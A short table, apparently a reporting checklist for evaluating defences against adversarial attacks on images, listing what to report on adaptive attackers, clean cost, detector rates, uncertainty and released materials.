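| Informed attacker | Results of an attack computed through the whole defence, with its own convergence check |
| Clean cost | Scores with the defence on and off, including on honest sellers' edits, and rivals at the same cost |
| Detectors | True and false positive rates, and precision at several plausible shares of attacked images |
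| Uncertainty | Numbers of held-out families, items and training runs, paired intervals, and any correction for many comparisons |
| Materials | Code, trained models and the result for every item under every attack |
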